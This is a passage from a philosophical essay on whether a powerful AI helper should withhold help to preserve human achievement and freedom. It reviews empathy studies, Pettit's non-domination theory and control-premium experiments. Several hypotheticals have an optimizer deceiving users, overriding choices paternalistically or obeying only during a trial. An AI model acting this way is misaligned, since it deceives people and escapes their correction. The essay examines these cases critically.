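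In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, Zhao (2025) repeated the study with a newer model and found a somewhat larger effect. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) found a smaller effect, and advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI did no better than advice labelled as AI alone. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) measured how people responded to a language model's or human experts' written replies about verbal harassment.

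| What differed | Source | Measure | Effect size (*d*) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Rubin and colleagues, first study | Empathy | 0.34 | Human label |
| Label | Zhao | Empathy | 0.47 | Human label |
| Label | *Influence of believed AI involvement* | Empathy | 0.27 | Human label |
| Actual author | *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* | Empathy | 0.56 | AI |
| Actual author | *Empathy on Demand* | Feeling heard | 0.82 | AI |

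The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* explains that when Rubin and colleagues had the AI write replies that mainly showed understanding, the label made almost no difference, but it did matter when the replies expressed shared feeling or concern. Similarly, most participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) thought the fundamental difference between human and AI empathy was that people share feelings and care. People seem to accept that a machine can understand their situation but doubt that it cares about them.

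A lower rating for the AI label may still reflect prejudice or unfamiliarity. Wakslak says that participants with a more positive view of AI lowered their ratings less, so the effect may shrink as people get used to AI. The researchers had also often deceived the people who gave the ratings. An optimizer that maximized how heard people felt would have AI write every reply and sign it with a human name. This would be a small experience machine, and we could not tell from people's high ratings whether they were missing anything.

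The choices people make when they know the source are better evidence. Rubin and colleagues offered participants an immediate reply from an AI or a later one from a human. Nautilus reports that 40 per cent chose to wait. Some waited just to have a person read their story, with no reply. They can't have been hoping for better advice, although they may have expected to feel better knowing that someone had read it.

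In the first study of Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht's *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), 152 participants imagined 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a card from one of two decks, truthfully marked "HUMAN" and "AI". They picked the human deck 57 per cent of the time, yet rated the AI replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale. Students had written the human replies. When a later study used replies from crisis responders and other people chosen for their skill, the rating gap shrank to about 0.2 points and the share of human choices rose to 62 per cent. The fourth study used troubles from participants' own lives, and the overall pattern held.

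The preference is real but modest. A quarter of the people in the first study chose AI most of the time, so they probably didn't think its sympathy was worthless. But nobody in that study was grieving, and people who have to choose 20 times may switch decks out of curiosity.

Psychologists have suggested that people value human empathy because it takes the other person's time and attention. The results on effort only partly fit this suggestion. Participants thought the AI replies showed more effort than the human ones. But in the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with a full point more empathy for human replies and only 0.59 points more for AI replies, so effort apparently counted for more when it came from a person.

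None of these experiments tests whether the response has to be free. The "other participant" in Rubin and colleagues' first study was supposedly a stranger replying as part of a study, which is very different from a friend who chooses to phone. People may therefore have preferred replies labeled as human because they wanted a response from someone with feelings, whether or not that person had chosen to reply. To test whether choice matters, researchers could use only human replies and tell some recipients that the writer had volunteered and others that the writer had been following instructions. If the replies described as voluntary meant more to people, that would support Sartre's view much more directly.

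### AI companions

A companion app offers many such replies over months or years. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* reports that nearly a quarter of American adults and 13 per cent of adolescents have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice, though these figures include people who asked an ordinary chatbot a single question.

The evidence about long-term use is weaker than the evidence about single replies. Zhao describes an earlier survey of people who used companions on Character.AI, in which more interaction was associated with lower well-being, although users also said the companions supported them and eased their loneliness. The survey can't establish which came first, since unhappy people may be more likely to look for a companion. *Perceived anthropomorphism of AI and belongingness need* (2026) has the same limitation. People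 who saw their AI assistant as more human-like felt more support from it and had a stronger need to belong. The support may have increased the need, or people who badly want company may be quicker to see a machine as human. A year-long trial that assigned people to an AI companion or some other source of company would help distinguish between these explanations.

Even an AI companion that made people happier might not give them what Pettit means by love. Nautilus reports that OpenAI made ChatGPT less effusively agreeable, then reversed the change after users complained that it sounded like a robot. The warmth they missed had depended on a company's settings, whereas a friend who becomes less warm usually does so for other reasons.

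Hegel's argument applies to AI companions that agree with everything. The psychologist Desmond Ong told the Association for Psychological Science that human connection requires exposure to disagreement. A companion that praises every poem its user writes gives her no more recognition than the slave gives the master. A designer could make the companion more critical, and its judgements of her poems might then be worth having. Whether they would also amount to recognition depends on whether the companion is someone who can recognize her.

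Some people know all this and use companions anyway. One participant in the interviews about chatbot empathy said that "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" that the AI has empathy, because it is more comforting. She is no more deceived than someone who cries at a film. This comfort may be well worth having for a person with nobody to talk to, and an optimizer that withheld it to make that person seek out human friends would risk leaving them lonely.

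It could also offer both. ElliQ, a robot companion designed to reduce loneliness, prompts its users to contact people they love. It can remind a widower to ring his daughter and suggest something to tell her, but whether she is pleased to hear from him is up to her.

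## Whether challenge and freedom survive when help is withheld

ElliQ could not make the widower's daughter glad to hear from him, so it withholds nothing by leaving her response to her. The machine at the foot of the mountain does hold back, because it could carry the woman to the summit in ten minutes and lets her climb instead. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful helper should often do this. But holding back may not preserve everything the lift would take away. The climb may seem pointless once she knows she doesn't have to make it. And if she can climb only because the machine allows it, she may be less free than she seems.

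### Unnecessary obstacles

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In *Games and the Good*, Hurka and Tasioulas disagree about what makes games worth playing. Hurka starts from Suits's definition and explains its three parts. The player aims at a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as standing on top of a mountain. Rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, such as chartering a helicopter. And the player accepts the rules willingly, because there would be no game without them. A farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford a machine is not playing a game, since he would rather use the machine.

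Mountaineering is already a game by this definition. Astral Codex Ten points out that people can hire a helicopter to the top of Everest today, and everyone knows that this is cheating. A faster way up therefore changes little for climbers. Farmers are affected much more, because their obstacles are necessary until a machine can do the work.

The player's willingness matters most when a helper withholds help. Suppose the woman would rather ride, but the machine refuses to take her because it has decided that climbing is good for her. She is then in the same position as the farmer, and her climb may still be an achievement on Bradford's account, but it is not a game. It would be a game if the machine offered her a ride and she turned it down. According to New Statesman (2019), a mountain climber would refuse a helicopter ride. So the machine doesn't need to withhold the ride to give the climb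 a point, and withholding it may not be enough.

Some people find it hard to keep refusing help. A tired climber below the last steep section might call the lift and regret it for years. Before she sets off, she could ask the machine to ignore any such request unless she is hurt. The machine would then withhold help under a rule she chose, much as a referee enforces rules the players have accepted.

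Suits's definition also suggests that a climb can still be a challenge when someone is sure to catch you. A rope catches people on an indoor climbing wall whenever they fall, yet they still fail to finish the hard routes. Being caught counts as failing to climb the route, so success is as difficult as it would be without the rope. The rope does remove the danger, and with it the chance to show courage.

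### Why difficulty might be worth choosing

A game can be difficult without being worth playing. Hurka argues that difficult activities are good in themselves, partly because, like Bradford, he thinks difficulty is central to achievement. He says much of difficulty lies in having to reach many goals as means to other goals. To score this, he counts 1 for each goal a person achieves, plus 1 for every other goal she achieved as a means to it.

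Suppose the woman's main goal is the summit. She must first reach a hut by dark, which requires finding the path and fording a river. The next day she must climb a ridge, which requires picking the right hour and placing her ropes well. The summit scores 7, the hut and the ridge 3 each, and the four smaller goals 1 each, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected goals would score only 7. If she takes the lift, she reaches the summit with no other goals along the way and scores 1. If she climbs and a storm turns her back just above the ridge, she still scores 10 for the other six goals, more than she would for reaching the summit by lift.

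Hurka calls his model artificial and admits that it doesn't cover purely physical difficulty. He isn't sure why we admire weightlifting but not pie-eating contests. The model therefore applies better to finding a climbing route than to the physical effort of climbing it.

Hurka finds a second value in the player's attitude. If difficulty is good, then loving an activity for its difficulty is good too. A woman who picks the ridge because it is hard has both goods. A professional golfer who plays only for the money has just the first, and a woman who walks because the machine won't carry her has at most the first. Hurka's account therefore gives a helper a reason to let people choose difficulty instead of imposing it on them.

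In his reply, Tasioulas contends that the main good in games is play, not achievement. If he is right, an afternoon of easy scrambling might be as good for the woman as the ridge, and a helper would have less reason to preserve difficulty. *Defending Games* rejects the search for a single value. It ties the value of playing a game to the struggle against obstacles, but argues that the struggle may be worthwhile for the achievement, aesthetic experience, education or fitness it brings. A machine could provide the fitness in another way, but it would be harder to provide the experience of struggling without the struggle, except in something like Nozick's experience machine.

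### Artificial purpose and real need

Bostrom relies on games to give people something to do in a world that doesn't need their work. Hammerton says Bostrom calls such invented tasks "artificial purpose". According to Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom offers sports and games to people who want drama, excitement and the possibility of failure. Someone who wants to make a mark on the world is harder to satisfy.

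A challenge can test a person even though somebody invented it. A crossword is no easier because its setter made up the obstacles, but the solver knows that it is a crossword and has agreed to be puzzled. If an optimizer secretly loosened a woman's bicycle chain so that she could fix it, she would not be playing a game, because she would think the problem was real and would not have agreed to it.

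Hurka uses medicine to show the limits of artificial purpose. He imagines a world where people can cure any disease by pushing a button. They could still go through all the procedures that doctors use today, which would be just as complex, but they would miss the further value of actually curing someone. Hurka thinks that an activity aimed at something good is itself better when it succeeds, which is why we should admire Nelson Mandela more than Tiger Woods. He accepts that even an ideal world would lack this good. G. E. Moore similarly observed that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain.

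A helper could make medical researchers' work needed again only by leaving some patients ill. Researchers who refuse the machine's cure have accepted an unnecessary obstacle, but their patients haven't agreed to it. The researchers could let the machine cure everyone and then work out the cure without looking at its answer, as readers of a chess column cover up the solution. This work would be difficult and wouldn't harm anyone, but no one would need it.

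So withholding help can keep tasks difficult with little harm to other people, but it can make someone's work important only if others still need help. Hurka doesn't think people should give up the ideal world to keep such work. He says the good of achieving difficult things can help make that world better on balance than any world where useful work is possible.

### Go and chess

Suits's definition implies that Go should have survived AlphaGo. Consulting a program during a match is cheating, just as carrying the ball to the hole is cheating in golf. Yet Danaher and Nyholm report that Lee Sedol retired in despair because he saw no point in playing when he could no longer compete with the machines. They also quote the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who found the outcome sad and wrote that it "did not feel like a win for humanity".

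The best players may want not only to beat their opponents but also to find better moves than anyone has found before, which is more like research than a contest. If so, AlphaGo would have undermined only the second aim for Lee, which fits his complaint that he could no longer be at the top. But he kept playing professionally for more than three years after losing to AlphaGo, and we can't infer much from one champion's retirement about the millions of people who were never going to be the best.

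Chess players have lived with superior machines for longer. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov kept competing until 2005. People still play for the world championship even though a program on a phone could beat any of them, so chess evidently still challenges them.

Trends in how many people play chess, and how well, would be better evidence than the careers of two champions, but they would be hard to interpret. More people might take up the game because they can now find an opponent online at any hour. Players might improve because they study with programs, even if they care about the game less than they used to. The share of gifted teenagers who still try to become professionals would be more informative, since they give up the most for a chance to be the best. Even from that, we could infer little about medicine, because a game of chess never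 had a useful result that a machine could take over.

### An intervener who never acts

In the earlier example, a hidden machine follows a woman up the mountain, ready to carry her to the top if she sits down, but she never does. *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) uses a similar case to argue against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise.

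In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black would rather not reveal himself, so he waits until Jones is about to decide. If he sees that Jones is going to choose something else, he will use a threat, a potion or direct interference with Jones's brain to change the choice. But Jones chooses the action for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that Jones deserves the same praise or blame he would have deserved without Black there, because Black's readiness to intervene played no part in what Jones did.

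Black has to know what Jones will decide, and Frankfurt suggests that a twitch in Jones's face might reveal it. A critic could object that if the twitch guarantees the decision, Jones was never free. The hidden machine avoids this difficulty because it can wait for the woman to sit down. It also has less power than Black, because it would only move the woman's body, whereas Black would change Jones's decision. So whether she climbs is up to her, even though she will reach the summit either way.

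If she knows about the machine, another of Frankfurt's examples fits better. He imagines several men who have each decided to do something and are then threatened with something terrible if they don't do it. One panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts only out of fear. Another takes the threat seriously but acts for the reasons he already had. Frankfurt holds the second man responsible for his action but not the first. Similarly, the woman may know that the machine will carry her if she stops, but she is still climbing for herself if she keeps going because she wants to climb. If she wants to stop and keeps going only to avoid being carried, the rest of the climb is much less her own.

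### A master who never interferes

Pettit, who holds that love requires more than actual kindness, takes a similar view of freedom. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, he defends the idea, which he traces to ancient Rome, that people are free only if nobody dominates them. Someone dominates you in a choice if they can interfere in it more or less as they please, for example by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misleading you about it.

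Pettit reaches this view in two steps. First, freedom requires that even the options you don't want be open, like doors you could walk through if you chose. If it required only getting what you want, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. (An optimizer could free people in the same way, by changing what they want.) Second, freedom requires that no doorkeeper be able to shut those doors at will. Even if he never shuts one, you go through only with his permission. For the same reason, a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes is still unfree.

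Pettit (2026) adds in *Domination and Subordination* that people can be dominated without knowing it, although the dominator must be aware of having the power. So the hidden machine would dominate the woman even if she never found out and had a wonderful day.

Frankfurt's view implies that the climb is entirely her own, and Pettit's implies that she is not free. Both can be true because they answer different questions. Frankfurt asks whether a person is responsible for a particular act, while Pettit says his subject is social freedom and not free will. A slave who writes a fine poem while his master leaves him alone deserves all the credit for it, and he is still a slave. Frankfurt even says that what Jones does is "not up to him". The two views would conflict only if people were free whenever they deserved credit for what they did, or if they deserved no credit for anything they did under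 another's power.

The more serious challenge to Pettit comes from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, and Pettit's recent paper is a reply to him. Kolodny thinks that having a master is bad because it makes you another person's inferior, and that only individual human beings can be inferior or superior to each other in this way. If so, a machine could not be anyone's master, although the people who control it could. Living under a machine's power may be dangerous, like living below a dam, but it would not be degrading.

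Pettit replies that slaves complain mainly of being at someone's mercy, and only secondarily of their rank. He uses the marriage in Ibsen's *A Doll's House* to show what Kolodny's view leaves out. Suppose the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora, but he is entirely well disposed towards her and even regrets having the power. As Pettit reads Kolodny, Torvald's attitude could be enough to solve the problem, whereas Pettit thinks Nora needs a change in the law. His argument is persuasive about husbands, but people who agree with him about Torvald may be reacting to the fact that he is a man with legal privileges over a woman, so the example doesn't show that they would object to a machine with the same power.

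### Three kinds of restraint

A helper might hold back because it chooses to, because a rule it can't change requires it to, or because the woman can dismiss it if it doesn't. As long as it holds back, the climb is equally hers in all three cases, but her freedom is not equally secure.

| Why the helper holds back | Can it interfere at will? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It chooses to | Yes | It changes its mind |
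| A rule that it can't change requires it to | No, but somebody else may be able to change the rule | The rule is wrong for the situation |
| She can dismiss it | Only until she dismisses it | She can't tell when she should, or it doesn't go |

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that a superintelligence that cares about people would still leave us unfree, because "the pets of kind owners are still pets". Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Sparrow thinks we would fail it because we would have a strong incentive to humour the machine, as dogs work to please the people who feed them. The same would be true of Yudkowsky's superintelligence, which sets up stable rules and withdraws, if it could return and change them whenever it liked.

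A rule that the helper can't change removes its discretion. Heitzig and Potham's machine, which commits itself in advance, would come close to this if it could not undo the commitment. Pettit compares laws to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being in the blood. A binding rule would likewise protect the woman whatever the helper wanted. But Sparrow doubts that people could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that a machine unable to want certain things would be a genuine agent. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, answers the second doubt by pointing out that most people are agents even though they are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun.

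Sparrow also worries that if the designers fix the machine's idea of our interests and get it wrong, nobody can correct it. For example, a rule against carrying anyone who has not asked for a lift would leave an unconscious climber on the glacier. The designers could keep the ability to amend the rule, but then they themselves would have power over the woman.

Kolodny objects that any group of strangers could in principle band together against you, so Pettit's theory would make everybody always unfree. Pettit replies by distinguishing an agent who has power over you now from the possibility that one will appear. By the same distinction, a company that can rewrite the rule tomorrow without asking anyone already dominates the woman, but nobody dominates her merely because strangers might one day get together and rewrite it.

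If she can dismiss the helper, she has a remedy for its mistakes. Kolodny also thinks unequal power is less objectionable when it is easy to escape. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already dominates its users, but the charge is weaker where they can easily switch to another system or do without one. Dismissing a system that runs the hospitals and the food supply would be much harder, even if everyone had a legal right to do it.

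The helper's ability raises a further problem. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) observes that institutions run by unelected officials avoid dominating the people they serve, to the extent that they do, because those people can still monitor, contest and overrule their decisions. When officials have too much power, people can replace them or limit their mandate. Neither remedy helps if the power comes from a gap in ability, and the paper concludes that Pettit's theory would need new work to deal with such a gap. The woman who let experts run her life for twenty years had a milder version of this problem, since she was free to dismiss them but might not have known when to.

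Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us but doubts that this would always be bad. He imagines that people grow decadent and decide to attack every alien civilization that might threaten their comforts. If their superintelligence can't act against their interests, they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. The future is plainly better if it can act against their interests and stops them. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with letting the right kind of agent stop us when it ought to, though he isn't confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind.

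His example concerns terrible harm to others, so it supports a power to prevent such harm but not a power over what people do with their own lives. A woman climbing a mountain threatens nobody, and a helper could have the authority to stop wars without the authority to carry her to the summit.

Whether living under a kindly power is bad in itself is a question of value. Suppose two women lead identical lives, but one lives near a machine that could interfere with her and certainly never will. Pettit would say that the woman near the machine is less free, because he thinks another's power over someone is a concern however unlikely it is to be used. Anyone who thinks the two women are equally well off probably objects to kindly masters only because they might turn unkind, and a reliable enough machine would meet that objection.

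Whether a particular rule binds the helper, or whether people can dismiss it, is a question of fact. They could order it to stop and see whether it did. But a machine with aims of its own might obey during a trial and not afterwards, so they would also need to inspect how it works. They would need to know whether they could still manage without it too, and could find out by doing without it for a month.

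## Whether people value doing things themselves: the experiments

People who went without a powerful helper for a month might manage well and still ask to have it back. Sceptics would expect this if the helper got better results, because they think people want to act and choose for themselves only for what it brings. Economists have tested this idea by measuring how much people will pay to keep control. If people pay even when they don't expect a better result, they seem to want control for its own sake.

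### Betting on oneself

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) asked participants to bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. An earlier working paper (Owens et al., 2012) describes the procedure. Each participant looked at each question on her own quiz and her partner's for fifteen seconds, and estimated her chance of answering each of hers correctly and her partner's chance with each of his. She then chose ten times between a bet that paid $20 if she got one of her questions right and one that paid $20 if he got one of his right.

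Suppose she gives herself a 60 per cent chance and her partner a 70 per cent chance. Betting on herself is worth $12 on average, and betting on him is worth $14. If she still bets on herself, she gives up an average of $2 by her own estimates. Overconfidence doesn't explain this choice, because her estimates already include any overconfidence.

If participants had cared only about money, their own estimates would have led them to bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of the choices. They did so in 64.9 per cent. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of her expected earnings from the bets, or $0.62 to $1.19 according to the working paper. But the most common amount given up was zero, and some people preferred to depend on their partner.

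People also know more about their own abilities than about a stranger's, and may avoid bets they know less about. The researchers therefore told some participants more about their partners, such as the partner's score on a practice quiz, but found little sign that this lowered the premium.

Participants all took the quiz, even if they had bet on their partners, whereas a climber who takes the lift gives up the climb. They therefore gave up money to make their earnings depend on their own performance, not to get the chance to solve the puzzles, so the experiment is better evidence about control than about achievement.

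### Choosing between equals

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured the monetary value people place on the right to make a decision. Participants could keep or hand over the right to decide about a project whose outcome also affected someone else. Each option led to a different gamble over money, and participants later valued such gambles separately. Suppose a woman is indifferent between keeping a decision and handing it over, but values the gamble from keeping it at £10 and the gamble from handing it over at £12. Making the decision herself must then be worth £2 to her.

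Because these decisions affected another person, some participants may have wanted power rather than autonomy. Researchers tried to separate these motives in decision-rights experiments in France and Japan. They tested whether people valued control because they wanted power, independence from other people or self-reliance. Only the desire for self-reliance explained a significant part of the value people put on control.

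Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, removed the practical benefit of choosing by offering people two options they liked equally. Participants first chose ten times between two lotteries. In every round, lottery A offered a 25 per cent chance of 600 points and a 75 per cent chance of 1,600 points. Lottery B offered even chances of 600 points or a larger prize, which the researchers varied until they found the amount that made the participant indifferent between the lotteries. For someone who cares only about the average payout, that amount is 2,100 points, since both lotteries then pay 1,350 on average. A more cautious person would need a larger prize.

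Participants then decided whether to pick between the two lotteries themselves, at a stated price, or let a stranger pick for them for free. Some prices were negative, meaning participants would receive a bonus for picking themselves. The stranger earned the same amount whichever lottery he picked. Someone who cared only about the lotteries would pay nothing to pick and would accept any bonus for doing so.

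In a further version, a coin toss replaced the stranger. The researchers also repeated the original version in a university laboratory with higher stakes.

| Who picks if the participant doesn't | Participants | Average price paid to choose | Would pay to choose | Indifferent | Would pay not to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger (online) | 1,422 | 67 points | 53.8% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| A coin (online) | 195 | 33 points | 46.7% | 22.1% | 31.3% |
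| A stranger (laboratory) | 123 | 43 points | 45.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

In the main online experiment, the average price was about 5 per cent of the lottery's value. Freundt and colleagues note that this is less than Bartling and colleagues or Owens and colleagues found, and think this is because their method removes more of the other motives for keeping control.

Two results suggest that people did not pay to choose just because they preferred one lottery, as they might have if the researchers had misjudged the point of indifference. Those who kept the choice split almost evenly, with 49.3 per cent picking lottery A. Among the half of participants who had answered most consistently, picking the better lottery could have been worth less than 1 per cent of its value, yet the average price was slightly higher, at 76 points.

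The average also combines people with opposite preferences. People who wanted to choose would pay 14 per cent of the lottery's value on average to do so, while people who wanted not to would give up 9 per cent to avoid it. An optimizer that gave autonomy the average weight in everyone's life would give the first group too few choices and the second too many. It also could not use the usual questionnaires to identify who was in each group, since answers about how much control people feel they have, or want, hardly predicted what they would pay.

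People paid roughly half as much to choose for themselves when the alternative was a coin rather than another person. Among the most consistent participants, the average fell to 15 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a group of 97. Much of the payment may therefore be for stopping another person from choosing for them. This gives some support to Kolodny, who thinks that only a human being can be anyone's master. But an optimizer, unlike a coin, has aims and can get to know people, so they might still object to it deciding for them.

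### When the other decider is an AI

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) compared people's willingness to delegate decisions to a human and to an AI. Participants made hiring decisions in one experiment and forecasts in another. They delegated too little to both the human and the AI, even when they knew that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that people who avoid algorithms may be less worried about AI than about giving up decisions at all.

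*Choose Your Agent* (2026) has similar results for negotiation. It compares an AI that advises people with one that negotiates in their place. People tended to prefer the adviser, although they would have earned more with the delegate. Some explained that with an adviser they "still have full control", while those who preferred the delegate liked having less to think about. Others rejected AI help altogether because they didn't trust it. Someone who expects the delegate to do badly has a practical reason to refuse it, so the money people gave up doesn't measure only how much they value control. Freundt and colleagues avoid this problem because their participants had nothing to lose from the stranger's choice.

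People sometimes give up control readily. The Swiss economics institute TWI reports that most people choosing between lotteries were willing from the start to delegate to an algorithm that picked whichever lottery paid most on average. Fewer would delegate to an algorithm that tried to infer their preferences from their past choices. This fits poorly with Valdman's view, in which ideal experts work from their client's values. The participants may have doubted that an algorithm could infer their tastes from a few choices, or thought that maximizing money was the right way to choose a lottery. Neither reason would apply to choosing a husband. Schaap, who had people choose between options that combined different amounts of control and benefit, also found that the trade-off depended on the context.

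People may be satisfied with a small part in a decision. According to *Don't patronize me!*, people refuse to use an algorithm that predicts much better than they do unless they can slightly change its predictions. The paper attributes this to a preference for authorship. If that is right, an optimizer could satisfy the preference just by letting people adjust each of its decisions by one per cent. They would accept its help and might feel that the result was partly their own, though they had almost no influence on it.

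### Surveys about the experience machine

People may refuse Nozick's experience machine for reasons other than wanting to do things themselves, such as a dislike of being deceived. But his argument against the machine relies on readers refusing it, so surveys of what people would choose are still relevant.

Most people say they would refuse to plug in to Nozick's experience machine. The share was 84 per cent in Weijers (2014), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, and 71 per cent in Hindriks and Douven (2018). But 9 per cent of the people who refused in Weijers's survey gave a reason like "getting out every two years would be depressing", which is an objection to the breaks, not to the machine.

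Hindriks and Douven also asked about a pill that produces pleasant experiences, and people were more willing to take it than to enter the machine. A pill is more familiar than a tank and disrupts a person's life less, so some of the reluctance to enter the machine is about tanks and electrodes. The pill also differs from the machine because someone who has taken it can still write a real novel.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells the story, a man comes to your door and tells you that your whole life has been a computer program. In the wording that McConnell Center (2022) quotes, he apologizes because someone else should have been connected. You can stay and forget the conversation, or go back to your real life.

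De Brigard gave different versions to groups of 24 students. In one, the student's real life was in a maximum-security prison, which is a good reason to stay connected whatever one thinks of reality. But many students also chose to stay in versions without the prison. De Brigard explains this by status quo bias, a tendency to prefer one's current situation. Since the same bias would make people refuse to enter Nozick's machine, he concludes that their refusal is not evidence that they value contact with reality. Weijers's *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* also argues that status quo bias best explains the refusals.

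Suppose 84 per cent of people choose reality when they think they are already living in it, and 50 per cent choose it when told they are on the machine. If status quo bias is equally strong in both directions, it shifts each figure by 17 percentage points, and 67 per cent would choose reality without it. The bias would then explain a good deal of the refusal to plug in, but a majority would still prefer reality.

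Even that calculation assumes that nothing else differs between the two questions. Someone who unplugs doesn't know what she will find, and De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, accepts that an aversion to risk may affect the answers. She may also stay for the sake of children she has loved for years, even after learning that they are part of the program. If so, the reversed question makes people seem less attached to reality than they are. The figures are also imprecise, because each group had only 24 students.

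De Brigard adds that people find meaning and fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But users of Second Life build things, run businesses and talk to each other. They really do these things, even though the surroundings are virtual, so their satisfaction is no evidence that people would be content with only the experience of acting.

Weijers (2014) argues that reversed scenarios are also biased, and ran experiments to construct a fairer one. One way to reduce the bias is to ask people about somebody else. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* notes that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently. A hedonist can say that people see more clearly when their own attachments are not involved, while a defender of self-authored goods can say that people know what their own projects mean to them but forget that strangers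 have projects too. An optimizer is in the adviser's position, so if the defender is right, people's advice to strangers is a poor model for it. The same paper reports evidence that professional philosophers are not immune to these biases.

Stevenson (2018) reports in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* that hedonists use such results to argue that there is no widespread intuition against their theory. The results do show that the intuition is less stable than Nozick assumed, but not that people are indifferent between doing something and only seeming to do it, because none of these scenarios varies only whether the person really does it.

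### Fulfilment and motivation

Surveys about everyday AI come closer to measuring whether people value doing things themselves. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) described 45 tasks that an AI agent might take over, from finding recipes to supporting someone in distress. Each of 289 American adults considered nine of them. People who worried that automating a task would make it less fulfilling were less willing to automate it, even after the researchers controlled for factors such as trust and expected savings. Many wanted the AI to do much of the work while they stayed involved or kept the final say.

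This suggests that people care about their own part in some tasks and not in others. They were more willing to hand over communication and travel than health or professional tasks. But a person might happily delegate a reply to a landlord and not a love letter, which may explain why some of Claude's users regretted sending messages it had drafted.

People in the survey were imagining what they would want, and someone who says that cooking fulfils her may still order a meal every night once an agent can arrange it. The term "fulfilment" is also ambiguous. A hedonist would say that people fear losing a pleasant feeling, while Bradford would say that they fear losing an achievement.

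In a review of earlier research, Wheeler and colleagues report that young professionals felt less productive and accomplished when ChatGPT removed the challenge and authorship from a task. People who published text that an AI had written for them felt less ownership of it. Both findings fit the idea of an achievement gap, but they describe how people felt about finished work and don't show whether those people would be less motivated to do the next piece.

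To test motivation, researchers could randomly assign people to write several reports with or without AI, then give everyone a similar task to do alone. They would need to measure both how long people kept working once they were free to stop and how interested they said they were. If the AI group gave up sooner, sceptics and defenders could still disagree about why. Working alone may feel slow and boring to people who are used to help, or they may have stopped caring about the work itself. An optimizer could prevent the boredom by never withdrawing its help, but continued help would only hide a loss of interest in the work.

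### Results that would favour one side

The three families of theories about well-being treat people's willingness to pay for control differently. For a desire theorist, it matters directly because it shows what people want. A list theorist can treat it as a clue that control is good for people, but not as proof, because people also pay for cigarettes. A hedonist can accept the control premium because choosing may be enjoyable, in which case a participant who gives up a few pence to choose a lottery is paying for that enjoyment.

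An experiment could separate the pleasure of choosing from choosing itself. Participants would pick between two equally good lotteries, knowing that a computer might secretly replace their pick with a stranger's. They could pay to make this less likely. One group would find out afterwards whose pick had counted, and the other never would. If only the first group paid, people would seem to want the experience of having chosen, as sceptics suspect. If both groups paid the same, that would be better evidence that people want their choices to have a real effect. It would not be conclusive, because a hedonist could still say that the second group was paying for peace of mind.

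A similar experiment could test whether people value doing things themselves. Researchers could offer amateur furniture makers a choice between spending an afternoon finishing a chair and receiving an identical finished chair plus an afternoon of something they enjoy just as much. People who preferred to finish the chair would seem to value making it for more than the chair and the enjoyment. Choosing the finished chair would count in favour of the sceptics.

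The stakes would also have to be higher. A price of 67 points in the online experiment came to less than 7p, and the average in the laboratory was about 22 Swiss centimes. Someone who gives up 5 per cent of a pound to choose a lottery might not give up £2,000 of a £40,000 salary to choose her own projects at work, or she might give up far more. Economists have suggested that some people accept lower pay to work for themselves because they value autonomy. But Freundt and colleagues point out that economists who say this are crediting autonomy with whatever the other measured factors don't explain, which may include the effects of things nobody measured.

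Short experiments also measure the value of one more choice to people who already make plenty. Freundt and colleagues suggest that another choice may matter less the more choices a person already makes, as with most things people consume. If so, even if 5 per cent is accurate for the participants, it would be far too low for someone whose optimizer had taken over everything else. People may also mind giving up a choice more than they would mind never having had it, in which case the experiments exaggerate its value.

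The sceptics' best evidence is the quarter or so of people who paid not to choose. Researchers could ask them again after someone else had made most of their everyday decisions for a year. If they wanted some of those decisions back, they had probably just been tired of choosing. If they still paid to avoid every choice, the sceptics' case would be much stronger, though a defender could ask whether a year of being looked after had changed what they wanted.
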